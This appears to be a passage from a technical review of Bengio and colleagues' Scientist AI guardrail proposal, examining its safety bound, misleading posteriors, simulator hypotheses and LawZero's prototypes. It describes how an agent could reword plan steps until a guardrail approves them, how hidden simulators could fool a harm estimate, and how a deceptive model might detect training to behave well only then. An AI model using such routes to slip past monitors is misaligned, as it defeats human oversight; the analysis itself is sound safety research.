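Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could severely harm 100 healthy users by influencing each of them over 100 critical turns, but only if its guardrail approved all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

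This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. A Predictor that has wrongly learned that gradual emotional influence is harmless makes all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million has learned this, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, however many users and turns there are.

An appendix gives a more detailed bound, in which common causes have a place. Written in words, it is

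dangerous share ≤ exp(training effect + initialization distortion + log of the number of harmful patterns − sparsity).

Sparsity measures how rare harmful error patterns would be if all error patterns with the same loss were equally likely. Initialization distortion measures how much more often randomly initialized networks produce harmful patterns than they would under that assumption. The training effect measures how much training can increase the share of harmful patterns.

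The appendix calculates sparsity for a symmetric case. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow that points in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm, so they account for m/d of the arrow's squared length on average. The Predictor is dangerous if they account for at least a fraction v. The sparsity is then

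(d/2) × [v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))].

These invented numbers illustrate how much a simplicity bias could change this. If d is 1,000,000, m is 20 and v is 1%, the harmful dimensions account for 0.002% of the squared length on average, and a Predictor is dangerous only if they account for 500 times as much. The sparsity is about 26,000, so the dangerous share is at most e^(−26,000), or about 2^(−37,700).

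Suppose that a 10,000-bit program produces the harmful pattern, and that random networks produce patterns of error with probability 2^(−length). The dangerous share is then at least 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,900). For the detailed bound to hold as well, the initialization distortion must be at least 19,000, which cancels nearly three-quarters of the sparsity. Increasing d to a billion would raise the sparsity to about 61 million but would not change the program's length or its share.

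A share of 2^(−10,000) would still be more than safe enough, but only because the program is so long, and a much shorter one might suffice. A Predictor that already represents emotional influence and harm might need only a few dozen bits to connect them wrongly. With a 50-bit rule, the share could be about 2^(−50), and training would no longer have to multiply it by an astronomical factor to make it large.

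Measurements of real networks suggest that the distortion can be large. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, the distortion canceled about 121 of the 128 bits of sparsity for the most common function. A harmful pattern would be more complex than that function, and some short programs are hard for networks to learn, so the danger may be smaller than it would be if probability followed program length.

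Bengio and colleagues suggest that initialization might help. If a new network's estimates start near 50%, few networks will give a dangerous action a low probability of harm. This is true of typical random networks, but a Predictor with low loss must already give most harmless actions a low probability of harm. The advantage may therefore disappear in the low-loss bands, which matter most.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a Predictor with widespread errors would have a higher loss and so belong to a different band. Training must give safety questions a minimum weight for such errors to count. But the loss is an average, so a narrow rule barely changes it. If safety questions have 1% of the weight and a harmful rule affects one in a million of them, the rule affects only a hundred-millionth of the total weight. They accept that sparsity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions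 that hardly change the loss.

The result is also very sensitive to v. If a Predictor is dangerous once the harmful dimensions account for 0.01% of the squared length instead of 1%, the sparsity in the example drops from about 26,000 to about 40.

### Patterns that training was never told to find

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training identifies the dangerous Predictors. Training could favor them only through an accidental link with something that does influence it, such as accuracy, coherence or the shape of the loss around a network.

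Training often finds coordinated patterns that nobody rewarded directly. The network in Belrose and Pope's example learned to add, although almost every function that fit its training examples would have failed on new problems. The models that Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained on bad medical advice became harmful in general. The Predictor's training would not reward bad advice, and its objective covers far more questions than the addition examples did. But both experiments show that training can favor a pattern that is extremely rare by count and not directly rewarded.

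Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by comparing Predictors with equal loss to see whether gradients, or other features that training responds to, also predict which ones are dangerous. They also suggest searching a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none could not confirm a share as low as 2^(−10,000).

The sparsity argument is also limited to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it offers little protection where one modest underestimate could lead to an irreversible decision.

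Uncoordinated errors in the Predictor can still let a harmful plan through if another system can search for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, at random. A plan that needs 100 approvals has a 10^(−300) chance of getting through on its first attempt. But an agent that can reword each step until the guardrail accepts it needs about 1,000 attempts per step, or 100,000 in total.

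This matters because LawZero's first planned use is to monitor untrusted agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", since no guardrail will be perfect. He proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable each answer is, so the guardrail can reject proposals when its uncertainty is high. In a later design, the same network would serve as both agent and guardrail, and its developers would train it not to exploit the guardrail's uncertainty. The safety paper does not cover adversarial questions.

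### A perfect copy of a misleading posterior

If a malign hypothesis has most of the posterior weight, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly could still be unsafe. In the earlier example, where a reassuring false theory has 99% of the weight, this Predictor's estimate of the risk would be 0.9%, when the real risk is 90%. Training wouldn't correct the estimate, because the loss is already zero.

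This Predictor would not count as dangerous under Theorem 5.26. Bengio and colleagues use the posterior's probabilities to calculate the harm from releasing a Predictor's answers, so the calculation leaves out any harm that the posterior does not predict.

They add a separate assumption, guardrail adequacy, which states that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the added risk of a whole deployment within the designers' limit. This needs its own assumption partly because small risks accumulate. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add up. The odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%.

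But guardrail adequacy also depends on the posterior's probabilities. A posterior that assigned no probability to a real hazard could meet the condition, because the expected harm from every answer would be zero. The assumption implies real-world safety only if the posterior is also accurate about what is harmful, which the theorem does not show.

The paper's accuracy results don't fill this gap. They assume one of the causal models is correct and describe what happens with unlimited data and computation. A malign hypothesis that matches the correct model on everything observed so far loses no posterior weight relative to it. More computation would then bring the network closer to a misleading posterior. A network too small to simulate the agents, or to reason about them in detail, might be safer than the posterior it was trained to approximate.

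Bengio and colleagues also expect a broad prior to give little weight to models that could support a harmful plan, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This applies the sparsity argument to the target instead of the network. The argument is weaker here because the prior explicitly favors short models, so if one short model can produce the coordination, it doesn't matter how many others cannot. Christiano's universes show how a short model might do this.

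Another requirement is that every rule governing a future event has also governed some past event. This excludes a model in which the laws of physics change next year. But agents in a malign hypothesis could follow a single rule throughout, such as sending accurate data until a decision is important enough to influence.

### When hidden agents choose the data

According to Appendix C.3 of the paper, a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because it has no goal that its answers serve. If a malign explanation came to dominate the posterior, users could discover it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. The guardrail would also become more cautious, since a hypothesis that models a malicious agent well gives a high probability to the harm the agent causes.

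The point about caution is convincing when the agent is part of the world the hypothesis describes. If the best explanation of some accounts is that an employee is stealing, the Predictor should expect more theft. The agents in Christiano's argument are different, because they simulate the world the data come from.

Simulators who control events as well as records can lower the guardrail's harm estimate. Suppose an AI system asks permission for an experiment that would release a deadly virus in the real world, and the simulators want the guardrail to approve it. If they let the simulated virus spread and falsify the simulated records, "The virus killed people" would be true in their simulation, and the harm estimate would rise, as predicted in Appendix C.3. But they could instead delete the simulated virus. Their hypothesis describes only the simulation, where the statement would then be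 false, so it would predict no harm even though people would die in the real world.

The claim that users could discover the explanation is stronger. Users could ask the Predictor whether hidden agents control its data, and it would answer with the combined weight of all the hypotheses in which they do. The agents cannot reduce that weight just by choosing the observations. If those hypotheses had 99% of the total weight, the Predictor would answer 99%, which would be a clear warning.

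However, someone would have to ask the question, because the guardrail's standard questions are about designated harms. The question would also have to mean the same thing in every hypothesis, which the formal definition does not guarantee. Each causal model supplies its own rule for every statement, including those nobody can observe. If a model is a universe whose inhabitants supply the answers, they could answer "no" when asked whether they exist, and no observation would contradict them.

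Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden meanings need longer descriptions. This is a good reason to doubt an arbitrary change of meaning, but a weaker reason when agents work out the false answers for themselves, because the agents' reasoning may add few bits to the program.

### Where an oracle becomes an agent

LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to act. LawZero wants to increase the first while limiting the other two. A critic in the discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic argues that an AI that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs "moves", although nothing inside it has changed. The critic also expects a powerful predictor to form hypotheses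 about itself, and thinks something like a persistent goal could arise wherever its world model differs from reality.

A commenter, apparently one of the paper's co-authors, argues that whether a system becomes a powerful agent depends heavily on its training signal. A system that acts many times a second and learns from a company's stock price over several years would almost certainly become one. A system that learns only from a score for each output, regardless of the output's consequences, is much less likely to. The critic agrees that such measures reduce agency but expects them to fail at superhuman capability. Another commenter adds that a less agentic method might need more computation to reach the same ability, and that the extra computation could bring some agency back.

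The co-author also explains why an oracle doesn't become an agent when people act on its answers. A dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it changes them if it expects people to respond differently. An oracle's answers instead depend on a standard, such as truth, that stays the same however people respond.

This is a good defense of an oracle whose target is sound. But if agents inside the dominant hypothesis choose the data with the user's response in mind, the answers depend on that response. Consequence-invariance would not prevent this, since it removes such dependence from the training process but not from the hypotheses the Predictor is trained to copy.

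*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success. Bengio acknowledges part of this problem, telling 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers harm an AI causes of its own accord, but not harm from people who misuse it or remove its guardrail. He now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, and wants international agreements as well as safer designs.

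### Prototypes

The guarantee applies only to Predictors trained from scratch. Bengio says that fine-tuning an existing language model would lose the guarantee, though he thinks the result would probably be fine anyway. The theorem concerns the share of networks with random parameters that are dangerous. A language model has already learned from human text how people deceive and pursue goals, so dangerous patterns might be much more common in it than in a random network.

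LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception declines as training continues. In early work, most of the openly available models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. These drops make it hard to tell whether LawZero's method reduces a model's real ability.

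In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. On November 10, Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* still described researchers as building the system. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor, but the page was incomplete, since it also omitted the July safety paper.

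The page did list a related experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere and colleagues blanked out part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the blanking method, known as dropout, during training, so a model might be able to recognize from its internal activity that it is being trained.

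A deceptive model could use such a signal to decide when to behave well. Bengio also wants to add noise during training to keep the process from concentrating on dangerous Predictors. That noise would affect the parameter updates rather than the network's activity, and the experiment does not show whether a network could detect it.
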